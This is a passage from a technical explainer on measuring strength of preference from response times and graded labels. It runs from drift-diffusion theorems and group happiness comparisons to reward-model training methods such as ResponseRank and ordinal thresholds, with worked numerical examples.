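The right comparison is between the times by which the person has made a fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* of her choices of the better option in each pair. For the first pair this fraction is 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and the fastest 43% of these choices are those with an advantage between 4 and 7. For the second pair it is 0.48/0.52, or 92%, and the fastest 92% are those with an advantage between 4 and 52. Both cutoffs fall at an advantage of 4, so they occur at the same time. With symmetric noise, the cutoff is at twice the mean difference, because the advantage is as likely to exceed that amount as to fall below zero. An earlier cutoff therefore means a larger utility difference, however noisy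 each pair is.

This can help decide between Ana's original utilities of 6, 4 and 1 and their squares, which both fitted her percentages when the noise could vary between pairs. The step from pool to library is larger than the step from library to park with the original numbers, but smaller with the squares. So the cutoff for library over pool should come before the cutoff for park over library if the original numbers are right, and after it if the squares are right. The theorem doesn't show that the steps are in the ratio 3 to 2, because nobody has specified how quickly times fall as differences grow.

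The third theorem also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every pair. With this assumption, we can predict choices between options that the person has never compared. Suppose Ana picks the park over the pool 90% of the time and the library over the pool 80% of the time.

1. The library's advantage over the pool exceeds its own average on half of all occasions. These occasions produce the fastest 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of her library choices. Suppose the slowest of these takes 4 seconds.
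2. When she compares the park with the pool, she makes seven ninths of her park choices within 4 seconds. That is 0.9 × 7/9 = 70% of all her choices between those two.
3. On that 70% of occasions, the park's advantage over the pool exceeds the library's average advantage. Because the noise is the same for every pair, this is also the probability that she will pick the park over the library.

Without response times, the prediction would depend on the link function. The same two percentages give 69% with a logistic curve and 67% with a normal one.

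These theorems are less useful than the drift-diffusion model when choices are unanimous. They apply only if the person sometimes chooses each option, and as *p* approaches 1, the fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* approaches zero, so the cutoff depends on a few of the fastest answers. For someone who chooses A 99% of the time, the cutoff is at the fastest 1% of her choices of A. Measuring the strongest preferences therefore still requires a specific model of how people decide.

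### When speed does not show strength

All these methods rely on response times falling as the utility difference grows, in the same way for every pair. Random variation in response times is only a minor problem for the first theorem. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that its condition still holds if each time is multiplied by a random factor unrelated to utility. Factors that differ systematically between pairs or between answers are a more serious problem.

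Response times also depend on how much there is to read. A person may take a minute to choose between two long letters, even if one is far better, but only a second to choose between two equally good slogans. An analyst can't always treat the time needed to process the options as a fixed delay and subtract it. *Information sources and congruency modulate preference-based decision-making processes* describes experiments in which people chose between two groups of food items. With more items in each group, people were slower and less accurate. The fitted drift was also lower, so low drift in these data was partly a sign of complicated options.

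Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that people choose quickly and accurately when one option is obviously better, even if the utility difference is small. A child choosing between two otherwise identical bicycles picks the one with a bell at once, although the bell adds little. Similarly, a reader may reject a spelling mistake faster than dangerous medical advice, because the mistake is easier to see. Speed and consistency both measure how easy a comparison is, so their agreement doesn't prove that either measures strength of preference.

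Within a set of similar questions, longer response times suggest smaller differences in value, but between minor and major decisions they may suggest the reverse. Ana may choose between tea and coffee in a second and spend a week on two job offers, even though getting the better job matters far more to her than getting the better drink. Chabris and colleagues explain response times by proposing that people keep thinking while it might improve the choice enough to justify the effort. If everything at stake became ten times as valuable and thinking took no more effort, a mistake would lose ten times as much, so it would make sense to think for longer. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann likewise treat response time as depending on the incentives and on what else the person could do with the time.

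Someone who has bought the same brand for years may pick it instantly out of habit while hardly caring which brand she gets. People also respond faster with practice, so Chabris and colleagues dropped the first two questions from their analysis of response times and corrected for the steady speedup over the rest. Without such a correction, preferences would seem to get stronger toward the end of a session.

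Slow answers may also reflect careful reasoning. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that one researcher might interpret a long response time as a sign that a person is well informed, while another might interpret it as a sign that the person has no evidence either way. Most of the decisions they studied took one to three seconds. They leave open whether evidence accumulation models also apply to slower, more complex decisions, in which a person might work through an argument and finish with a strong preference.

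## Differences between people in caution and speed

Response times are harder to compare between people than within one person, because people differ in how much evidence they gather before choosing. Suppose Grace and Henry choose between A and B as the drift-diffusion model describes. Both have a drift of 1, but Henry waits for twice as much evidence.

| | Drift | Caution | Chooses A | Mean time (seconds) |
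|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Henry | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Henry and Grace have the same drift, so if drift measures strength of preference, they care equally. An analyst who looked only at response times would then be wrong to conclude that Henry cares less because he takes two and a half times as long as Grace. It would also be a mistake to infer from choices alone that he cares more because his log-odds are 4 and hers are 2.

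### Separating caution from drift

The two errors go in opposite directions, so an analyst can correct them by using choices and times together. Multiplying half the log-odds by the ratio of mean signed choice to mean time gives the square of the drift. This is 1 × 1 = 1 for Grace and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for Henry.

Non-decision time distorts this result. If reading and pressing a key take half a second, Grace's estimated drift falls to 0.78 and Henry's to 0.89, so Henry seems to care slightly more.

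The spread of the times solves this problem. A constant delay raises the mean but doesn't affect the variance, which for drift *v* and caution *a* is

variance = (*a*/*v*³) × [tanh(*av*) − *av*/cosh²(*av*)]

Grace's log-odds are 2, so *av* is 1 and the variance formula reduces to 0.34/*v*⁴. If the variance of her response times is 0.34, her drift (*v*) and caution (*a*) are both 1. The model then predicts a mean decision time of 0.76 seconds, and the rest of her mean response time is non-decision time.

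With 100 of Grace's answers, this method estimates her drift with a standard error of about 13% and her caution with a standard error of about 8%. Reducing the error in her drift to 4% takes about 1,000 answers. Henry is harder to measure because he picks B less than twice in 100 choices on average. About one in six sets of 100 choices will contain no B, which makes his estimated log-odds infinite. The method is also sensitive to distraction. If one of Grace's 100 answers takes ten seconds because her phone rings, her estimated drift falls by a quarter.

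Fitting the whole distribution of response times makes better use of the data. Fuller versions of the diffusion model also let the drift and the starting point vary from one answer to the next, but Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020) warn in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* that researchers often can't estimate this variation reliably.

### Drift in units of a person's own noise

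Even perfect estimates of drift wouldn't show whose preference is stronger. The formulas so far set the variance of the random movements in evidence to 1 per second. If their standard deviation is *s* instead, the model predicts

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

Multiplying the drift *v*, the caution *a* and the noise *s* by the same number *c* changes neither prediction, because *av* and *s*² both grow by a factor of *c*² and *a*/*v* stays the same. The rest of the data doesn't change either, because every path of evidence becomes *c* times as high and the boundaries are *c* times as far away, so each path reaches the same boundary at the same moment.

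Donkin, Brown and Heathcote, in *The overconstraint of response time models*, note that all evidence accumulation models have this property, so an analyst has to fix one parameter before estimating the others. Suppose a third person, Iris, has drift, caution and noise all equal to 3. Her choices and response times have exactly the same distribution as Grace's. If drift equals the utility difference, A matters three times as much to Iris as to Grace, but no number of answers would reveal it. Carla and Dan, who made the same choices with different utilities and different noise, could have the same response times too.

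Comparisons between people also depend on which parameter the analyst fixes. With everyone's noise set to 1, Grace and Henry have the same drift. With everyone's caution set to 1 instead, the model fits the same data equally well, but Henry's drift and noise are both 0.5, so he seems to care half as much as Grace.

The problem is smaller within one person. If Grace is equally cautious with every question, an analyst can fix her noise level for one question and estimate it for the rest. Donkin and colleagues argue that researchers usually fix more values than they need to. But the analyst must also fix a value for Henry, and the data don't show how it relates to Grace's.

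Drift may also differ between people for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Theisen and colleagues note that people with greater cognitive abilities tend to have higher drift. If one person's drift is twice another's, that person may care twice as much or may extract evidence twice as fast.

### How much caution varies

Roger Ratcliff introduced the drift-diffusion model to psychology in 1978, and he and others have since used it to study why older people respond more slowly. Theisen and colleagues combined results from 1,503 participants in such studies, with a mean age of 21 in the younger groups and 70 in the older groups.

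| Parameter | Older minus younger, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Caution | +0.73 |
| Non-decision time | +1.67 |
| Drift in perceptual tasks | −0.61 |
| Drift in memory tasks | −0.33 |
| Drift in telling words from non-words | +0.62 |

If caution follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, the average older person is more cautious than about 77% of younger people. The results varied widely between samples, and tests suggested publication bias for all three parameters, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. But older people's greater caution would mislead anyone who treats slow answers as a sign of weak preference, because older people would seem to care less about nearly everything. In *Age-related fornix decline predicts conservative response strategy-based slowing in perceptual decision-making*, older adults were slower than younger ones mainly because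 they were more cautious, and their accuracy and drift were no different.

People can change how cautious they are. They typically require more evidence when an experimenter asks for accuracy and less when the experimenter asks for speed. A review of research on aging, *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making*, describes a study in which practice brought older people's caution close to that of younger people. A measurement of someone's caution at the start of a session may therefore be out of date by the end.

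Caution is partly a personal style. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional control* reports that in nearly all of the datasets it analyzed, people who were cautious in one task tended to be cautious in others. One of the exceptions was a dataset that included older adults. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* found that older people were more cautious overall across 18 tasks, but in several of those tasks caution or non-decision time had no relation to age.

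Caution appears to be only roughly stable across tasks, so a researcher who measured it in a simple test could correct a person's response times in other decisions only approximately. The evidence comes mainly from tasks with right answers, such as recognizing words or judging brightness. Someone anxious to avoid mistakes in a memory test may be much less careful when choosing a snack. The model's parameters also don't always separate neatly. In some experiments, asking people to hurry changed their estimated non-decision time as well as their caution.

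### Happiness surveys

Economists have begun to use response times to compare groups of people who each answer a question only once. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) starts from a problem with happiness surveys described by Bond and Lang (2019). If 80% of married people and 70% of unmarried people call themselves "rather happy", married people may still be less happy on average, because the answers don't show how happy or unhappy anyone is. Without assumptions about the distribution of happiness, a survey with two possible answers can rank the groups by average happiness only if everyone in one group is happy and everyone in the other is unhappy.

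Liu and Netzer assume that people answer faster the further their happiness is from the point where they would switch answers. They also assume that this point, and the relation between distance and speed, are the same for everyone. Group A is then happier than group B, in the sense that a larger share of A lies above any given level of happiness, if two conditions hold for every time limit:

- At least as large a share of A as of B has answered "happy" within the limit.
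- At most as large a share of A as of B has answered "unhappy" within the limit.

Liu and Netzer tested whether people with more extreme views answer faster, using a survey of nearly 7,500 Americans about happiness, work, trust, politics and other subjects. After each answer, a follow-up question asked people to refine it, for instance to "very happy" or "moderately happy". Those who gave the more extreme refinement had answered the original question faster on average in all 28 comparisons, but only seven of these differences were significant at the 1% level in the raw times. To adjust for general differences in speed between people, Liu and Netzer divided each person's times by the time that person took to state their marital status. After this adjustment, 25 of the differences were significant.

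After this correction, people with more extreme views took 36% less time to answer than people with moderate ones. When Liu and Netzer compared each person's answers only with that person's other answers, the difference fell to 10%. Some of the 36% difference may therefore come from people who answer both quickly and emphatically, whatever the subject.

Dividing by a baseline time removes differences in speed that affect every question in the same proportion, but differences in caution affect some questions more than others. Suppose Grace and Henry also answer a baseline question so easy that their drift is 10. Ignoring non-decision time, Henry takes twice as long as Grace to answer it. Dividing by their baseline times makes him seem 27% slower than Grace in choosing between A and B, instead of 153% slower. But if their drift for another pair is only 0.1, he takes four times as long as she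 does and still seems twice as slow after the correction. Liu and Netzer acknowledge another limit, that one group may pay less attention than another to a hard question about happiness but not to an easy one about marriage.

In the data, married people met both conditions for being more satisfied with their work than unmarried people. Men did not meet both conditions for being happier overall than women, because men gave some "unhappy" answers faster. They did meet a weaker condition for being happier on average.

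### Who likes it more?

*Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) directly compares groups' strength of preference, defined as the average utility difference between two options. Let *H*(*t*) be the share of a group that has chosen *x* by time *t* minus the share that has chosen *y*. If *H*(*t*) is at least as high in group A as in group B for every *t*, group A prefers *x* to *y* at least as strongly as group B does.

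The reason is that a group's average utility difference is

∫₀^∞ *H*(*r*(*s*)) d*s*

where *r*(*s*) is the time a person takes when the utility difference has size *s*. If both groups have the same *r*, the group with the higher *H* at every time must have the higher average. Nobody needs to know the shape of *r*, but it has to be the same for both groups.

In the invented figures below, younger and older people have identical preferences, and 70% of each group choose *x*, but the older people take twice as long to make each decision.

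| Time limit | *H* for younger people | *H* for older people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 points | 8 points |
| 4 seconds | 34 points | 20 points |
| 8 seconds | 40 points | 34 points |
| None | 40 points | 40 points |

The younger group's *H* is never lower and is sometimes higher, so the rule wrongly implies that younger people prefer *x* more strongly.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani first tested their method on 1,102 people in the UK, using questions with predictable answers. When people judged which of two lines was longer, the method usually ranked larger differences in length above smaller ones. It also detected that people were more willing to give money to their favorite charity than to their least favorite. In another test, people were randomly assigned to read about the consequences of road safety policies in terms of either deaths or lives saved. Those who read about deaths showed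 a stronger preference for the more expensive policy. Random assignment makes a shared *r* plausible because it tends to balance fast and slow people between the groups.

In their second survey, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani asked 1,202 people 22 questions about subjects such as gender quotas and vaccination, and compared groups that differed in age, sex, income or politics. For nearly 40% of the questions, the shares of answers differed significantly between the groups, but the method did not support a difference in strength of preference. The researchers suspect that in several of these cases people gave the answer they thought others would approve of. They deliberately did not correct for differences in response speed, although they expected age to affect speed and advise other researchers to make the correction. Differences in caution could therefore explain some of the cases where the answer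 shares and the method disagreed, at least in the comparisons by age.

They also criticize Liu and Netzer's statistical test, which assumes that the conditions hold unless the data contradict them, and so can refute a ranking of two groups but not establish one. Their own test requires that the confidence intervals for the two groups' *H* never overlap, except among the fastest 5% of answers.

### Response times and comparable units

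Assuming that everyone shares the same relation between response time and strength of preference amounts to assuming a common unit of utility. It implies that if two people answer in the same time, their utility differences are the same size, which would be the wrong result for Grace and Iris. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani acknowledge that their approach, like utilitarianism in general, requires units of utility to be comparable between people. They suggest that the relation may be neurophysiological and so independent of the groups. But even if everyone's brain turned evidence into decisions in the same way, people could still differ in caution.

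In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) work out how much people must have in common in the way their response times relate to strength of preference for each kind of conclusion to hold.

| Conclusion | Sufficient assumption about the relation |
|---|---|
| A group prefers *x* to *y* on average | Same for both answers |
| A larger share of group A than of group B lies above every level of happiness | Same for both groups |
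| Group A is happier than group B on average | Same for both groups and both answers |

They compare their approach to that of social choice theorists, who classify welfare rules by how measurable and comparable each rule requires utilities to be.

They applied the third row to an old idea often used to argue for redistribution, that extra income adds less happiness the more income a person already has. Using Liu and Netzer's survey, they compared people with middle incomes to an equal mixture of people with low and high incomes. The data were consistent with the middle group being happier on average and firmly rejected the conditions for the opposite ranking. This supports the idea only if rich and poor people who answer equally fast, after correcting for each person's general speed, are equally far from the point where they would switch answers.

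Benkert and colleagues tested a different application against people's later choices. They used answers to a moral dilemma, whether it is acceptable to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, to predict which groups' answers would differ most from these in a version where pulling a lever diverts the trolley and kills one person instead. People who slowly answer that pushing the man is wrong are probably close to indifferent, so groups with many such people should differ more between versions. The method made predictions for eight of nine pairs of groups, such as women and men, and all eight were correct. However, it also uses how many people in each group objected to pushing the man, so choices alone may explain part of this success.

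Liu and Netzer offer a way to rank two groups without assuming that response time relates to strength of preference in the same way in both. If the response times within each group show that group A's average utility is above the point where people switch answers and group B's is below it, A's average must be higher. The groups don't need a common unit, because a positive number is greater than a negative one in any units. But the method can't rank groups whose averages are on the same side of that point, and it still requires comparability within each group, because a group's average combines different people's utilities. If a group's cautious members tend to prefer *x* and its hasty members *y*, their response times can give the wrong sign for the average.

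## Reward models trained with response times and graded labels

Response times are easiest to use when people answer the same question many times. Reward model training data rarely include repeated judgments, because most pairs of responses are judged only once, by one annotator, and so have no choice percentage or average response time. Researchers have tried to learn strength of preference from such data by recording how long each judgment took, or by asking annotators to grade how much better the preferred response is.

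### Combining times across different questions

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that repeatedly asks customers to buy or skip a product. Most customers skip almost everything, so their choices hardly distinguish a mildly unappealing product from one they hate, but how quickly they skip each product might show the difference.

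Li and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as price and size. For each question, their estimator divides the mean signed choice by the mean decision time. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals drift divided by caution, and under their assumption it is proportional to the same weighted sum of the differences in features. Linear regression across many different questions therefore recovers the relative weights. The usual alternative is logistic regression on the choices alone.

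Response times help most when preferences are strong. For one repeated question and a known caution of 1, the formulas imply that estimating a drift of 1 from choices alone takes 1.8 times as many answers as estimating it equally well from choices and response times together. The ratio rises to 7 for a drift of 2 and about 190 for a drift of 4.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a *bandit* problem, in which a program chooses which questions to ask and tries to find a person's favorite option within a time limit. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets, then simulated that person's answers. The program picked the wrong favorite less often when it used response times as well as choices, even when it treated the whole response time as decision time. But the simulated participants follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, so we can't tell from these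 tests how well the method works for real people who don't.

The ratio still requires an average time for each question. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, handle pairs that come up only once by training a network to predict the average time from the content of the pair. Let *Y* be the choice (+1 or −1), *T* the actual decision time, *t* the predicted average time and *r* the reward difference. With a caution of 1, the average choice equals *r* times the average time, so one could adjust *r* to minimize (*Y* − *rt*)². However, any error in *t* then carries over to *r*. Their *orthogonal loss* adds a correction based on *r*₀, a rough first estimate of the reward difference:

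[*Y* − (*T* − *t*)*r*₀ − *rt*]²

Suppose the true reward difference is 1, which makes the average choice and the average time both 0.76, but the predicted time is 10% too high. Without the correction, the estimated difference is 0.91. With the correction and a first estimate of 1.2, it is 1.02. The correction uses the gap between the predicted time and the actual average time to cancel most of the error. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the predicted time and the first estimate.

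Sawarni and colleagues say that a mistake about non-decision time also has only a small effect. But if half a second of reading time remains in both the actual and the predicted times, it cancels out of *T* − *t*, so the correction can't remove it. The estimate then falls from 1 to 0.60, and a true difference of 4 appears as 1.3.

### Ranking answers by speed

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of the times:

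1. Group the comparisons so that speeds within a group are comparable, for example by annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Place an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Score each comparison by the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one.
5. Adjust the reward model to make the rankings as probable as possible under the *Plackett–Luce model*, which applies Luce's rule to each place in turn, as rank-ordered logit does.

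Suppose an annotator makes three comparisons in 2, 5 and 9 seconds, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0.5. The comparisons are ranked from fastest to slowest, followed by an anchor with a score of 0. Under Luce's rule, the fastest comparison ranks first with probability *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹ + *e*^0.5 + *e*⁰) = 0.58. The second then ranks ahead of the third and the anchor with probability 0.51, and the third ranks ahead of the anchor with probability 0.62. The whole ranking has probability 0.18. If all three scores were 1.2, the probability would be 0.10, so training spreads the scores out, with higher scores for faster comparisons. The anchor makes training favor positive scores, and a positive score means that the chosen response has the higher reward. In a group with a single comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so developers can include data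 without response times.

If one annotator takes twice as long as another over every comparison, their rankings are the same. An interruption can move a comparison to the bottom of its ranking but has no further effect. However, ranking also removes any sign that one annotator cares more than another, because someone who cared three times as much about every comparison would produce the same order. The method also fits a single reward function to all annotators.

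The sizes of the scores still depend on an assumption about noise. Under Luce's rule, a comparison with a score of 2 ranks above one with a score of 1 in 73% of cases, and people choose a response over one that is a unit worse at the same rate. The same unit therefore has to describe both how reliably people choose and how reliably speed reflects strength of preference. If speed reflects strength less reliably than the rule assumes, the fitted scores move closer together.

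### Why accuracy can't measure learned strength

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by how often it scores the response that people prefer higher than the alternative. This accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so Ana's utilities of 6, 4 and 1 would be as accurate as their squares, 36, 16 and 1. In one of Sawarni and colleagues' simulations, correcting for errors in predicted response times reduced the mean squared error of the rewards from 10.3 to 9.3 but did not improve the model's accuracy in choosing between new options.

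Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose the *Pearson distance correlation*, which is the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and learned utility differences across many sampled pairs of options. It equals 1 if the learned differences are proportional to the true ones. It does not depend on the zero or unit of either utility scale, or on the direction of the preferences, so a model that reversed every preference could still score 1.

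If Ana's true utilities are 6, 4 and 1, the tripled utilities score 1 and the squares score 0.84. Kaufmann and colleagues treat any value significantly above 0 as evidence that a model has learned something about distances, but part of that value can come from order alone. Any utilities that rank Ana's three options correctly make the gap between park and pool the largest, which guarantees a correlation of about 0.19 or more.

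They used the measure in simulations, where the true utilities are known. Each of 100 trials had a randomly generated utility function, 50 training comparisons and five groups of answers with different typical speeds. The table compares the Bradley–Terry model (BT) with ResponseRank (RR).

| How they simulated the answers | Distance correlation, BT | Distance correlation, RR | Accuracy, BT | Accuracy, RR |
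|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, separate noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match the Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. The gain was smallest for the drift-diffusion model, which had the noisiest times. The distance correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42 when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all answers together despite the different speeds, and to between 0.23 and 0.27 when they shuffled the times. Both results are worse than ignoring the times.

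Nobody knows real people's true utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using the scores of a Bradley–Terry model trained on a much larger dataset instead. That would show whether a method approaches those scores with less data, but it assumes that differences between Bradley–Terry scores measure strength of preference. Because the measure doesn't depend on units, it also can't show whether two people's utilities are comparable.

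### Adapting to new people

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to predict the choices of people whose preferences differ from any in the training data. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes several comparisons from a new person as input and predicts that person's next choice without retraining.

Sun, Xu and Wei analyze a simple one-layer transformer that averages the examples and applies a fixed linear formula to the result. With choices alone, this average rises more and more slowly as preferences get stronger, so no single linear formula is right for everyone. The ratio of average choice to average response time rises in proportion to the strength of preference, so one formula works for everyone. To calculate the ratio, they assume that several annotators with the same reward function answer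 each question.

They say that adapting from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for more powerful networks, but they prove this only for the one-layer network. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, logistic regression on enough of a person's choices would recover the relative sizes of that person's utility differences.

The table shows how accurately GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted choices after training on each kind of data. The food data come from 42 people who each chose repeatedly between two pairs of foods, knowing they would receive a random food from the pair they picked. The food results are for 16 example choices.

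| Data | People similar to those in training | New kinds of people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated, choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Foods, choices only | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Foods, choices and times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

The food results are more persuasive because the choices and response times are real. But participants had already rated every food, and GPT-2 received these ratings, so it only had to learn how each person combined them. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model learned how strong their preferences were.

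### Real response times on long texts

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated answers.

| Experiment | Choices | Signal of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, favorite options | Simulated from models of real participants | Simulated times |
| Sawarni and colleagues, AI-generated images | Simulated from an existing reward model's scores | Simulated times |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, random utilities | Simulated | Simulated times |
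| Kaufmann and colleagues, simulated robots and driving | Simulated | True difference in reward |
| Sun, Xu and Wei, random preferences | Simulated | Simulated times |
| Sun, Xu and Wei, foods | Real | Real times |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, language model responses | Real | Real times, annotator agreement or stated strength |

Only the last experiment used real response times on long texts. Its data come from MultiPref, in which 227 annotators compared language model responses, with four annotators for each of 10,461 pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen annotator's choice per pair and ranked the comparisons by several signals. They then measured how well each model picked the better responses in RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

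| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Real annotation times | 47.2% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by real response times was no better than ranking at random, and worse than ignoring times. Ranking by agreement gave the best result and matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs, but it requires four judgments per pair instead of one. Agreement also measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it.

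One reason for the failure is that the recorded times included answering further questions and writing justifications. Another is that they included time spent reading. Within a typical annotator's answers, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts but only −0.08 with agreement. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement was −0.05. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for strength of preference, so these correlations alone don't prove that the times were uninformative, but the benchmark results also suggest that they were.

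A simpler task would remove the extra questions, but annotators would still have to read the texts. Suppose they need one second to decide when their preference is strong and two when it is mild, and their reading times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Estimating the one-second difference with a standard error of half a second would take 3,200 comparisons of each kind. Adjusting for length helps only if annotators read everything. They may skim, or stop at the first serious error, so that their time depends on where the error is. The food experiment suggests that real response times can improve predictions when people can grasp the options quickly. For long texts, the evidence for using response times still comes from simulations.

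### Graded labels

Graded labels can show differences in strength of preference that choices alone can't. An annotator who always prefers a correct response to one with a spelling mistake, and a safe response to one with dangerous medical advice, can label the preferred response "slightly better" in the first case and "much better" in the second.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to use grades in training:

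- In work on Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart.
- The developers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, multiplied the training penalty by 3, 2 or 1. This has the same effect as including the most strongly graded comparisons three times.
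- Others treat the grades as choice probabilities, such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. The scores then aim for differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

In each case developers choose the numbers by judgment, so they partly decide in advance how much stronger "significantly better" is than "slightly better".

Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. If *s* is the difference between the scores of A and B, the probability that an annotator's grade falls below a threshold *ζ* is 1 / (1 + exp(*s* − *ζ*)). Suppose a five-point scale runs from "B is much better" to "A is much better", with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If A scores 1 higher than B, annotators call A much better 27% of the time, slightly better 35%, and equal or worse 38%. If A scores 3 higher, they call it much better 73% of the time. A second version of the method penalizes a score difference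 for each threshold it is on the wrong side of, without modeling probabilities.

Both versions roughly matched or beat the older methods on benchmarks. They also predicted about 85% of grades in new data to within one level, a lenient test that counts "slightly better" as correct when the annotator answered "better". Without a penalty on large values, the scores and thresholds can grow without limit when the data are perfectly ordered, just as scores can in the Bradley–Terry model when choices are unanimous.

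The thresholds are the same for every annotator, but people use grading scales differently. Suppose a response is 2 units better for both Carla and Dan. If Carla says "much better" for any difference above 1 and Dan only for differences above 3, a model with shared thresholds will estimate a stronger preference for Carla. Estimating separate thresholds for each annotator doesn't fully solve this, because if Dan's utilities, noise and thresholds were all three times Carla's, they would give the same grades with the same frequencies.

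Kaufmann and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking stated strengths only within each annotator's answers. A third of the comparisons then couldn't be paired with one of a different grade, and the gain of 0.6 points over the Bradley–Terry model was not statistically significant. When they measured agreement, they counted a slight preference as half of a clear one. Counting it as a quarter or three quarters made little difference, so the benchmark can't show which value is right. Asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response puts their answers in an explicit unit, but a dollar may not be worth the same to all of them.

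## What one reward model fitted to many people recovers

Few datasets contain response times or grades. Most reward models learn from plain choices, which developers pool from many annotators. Because annotators rarely judge the same pair twice, the size of a score difference has to be estimated from choices about other pairs and choices by other people.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between a short answer and a detailed one, each with a different question and annotator. The short answer wins 574 times. If nothing else in the texts helps predict the choices, the reward model fits best when it gives short answers a 57.4% chance of winning, so it scores them ln(574/426), or about 0.30, higher than detailed ones. This could mean that everyone slightly prefers short answers, that short answers suit about 57% of the questions, or that about 57% of annotators always prefer short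 answers.

### The case that scores measure differences

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models do learn something about strength of preference. Developers train them with a *proper scoring rule*, a measure of error that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, correct probabilities require correct utility differences. Neural networks also tend to give similar texts similar scores, so each comparison helps determine the scores of other responses. Their evidence is simulations in which the distances between Bradley–Terry scores were clearly correlated with the true distances. Part of that correlation can come from ranking the responses correctly, and the simulated choices all came from a single utility function, so the simulations included no disagreement between people.

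Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward varies smoothly with the features of a text, the score differences of a Bradley–Terry network approach the true differences as comparisons accumulate. Their bound on the error is proportional to 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is close to the choice probability. This factor is 4 at 50% and about 100 at 99%, so the guarantee weakens as preferences get stronger. The proof also assumes that everyone shares one true reward function.

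### A separate zero for each prompt

Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 2 and 1, and two answers to a medical question scores of 5 and 1. Adding 10 to both poems' scores wouldn't change the model's predictions for these comparisons, so the comparisons can't show whether the better poem is a better response than the better medical answer. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the same is true of whole subjects. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't determine how the poems' scores relate to the code's.

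Whitfill and Slocum prove that these missing constants don't affect the choice between language models. Two reward functions imply the same preferences between models exactly when we can turn one into the other by multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant that can differ between prompts. Every model answers every prompt, so the constants add the same amount to each model's total.

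But the multiplier must be the same for all prompts. A developer choosing whether to improve the poems or the medical answers needs to know whether the medical gap of 4 is really four times the poetry gap of 1. That follows only if annotators are equally noisy about both, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If they are twice as noisy about medicine, the true medical gap is eight times the poetry gap.

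Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would also link the constants. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, the responses in such pairs differ more in quality on average, so annotators label more pairs correctly. This helps put the scores in the right order, but their error bound implies that pairs close in reward are better for measuring the differences between scores.

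### When annotators disagree

Fitting one reward model to many people can go wrong when their preferences differ. Suppose 70% of people prefer the short answer by 0.3 and 30% prefer the detailed one by 1, in a common unit of utility. Everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same *beta* (the inverse of the noise scale), which we set to 5. A person then chooses the short answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5*d*)), where *d* is its advantage in utility for that person.

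| | Advantage of the short answer | Chooses the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of people | +0.3 | 81.8% |
| 30% of people | −1 | 0.7% |
| Average | −0.09 | 57.4% |

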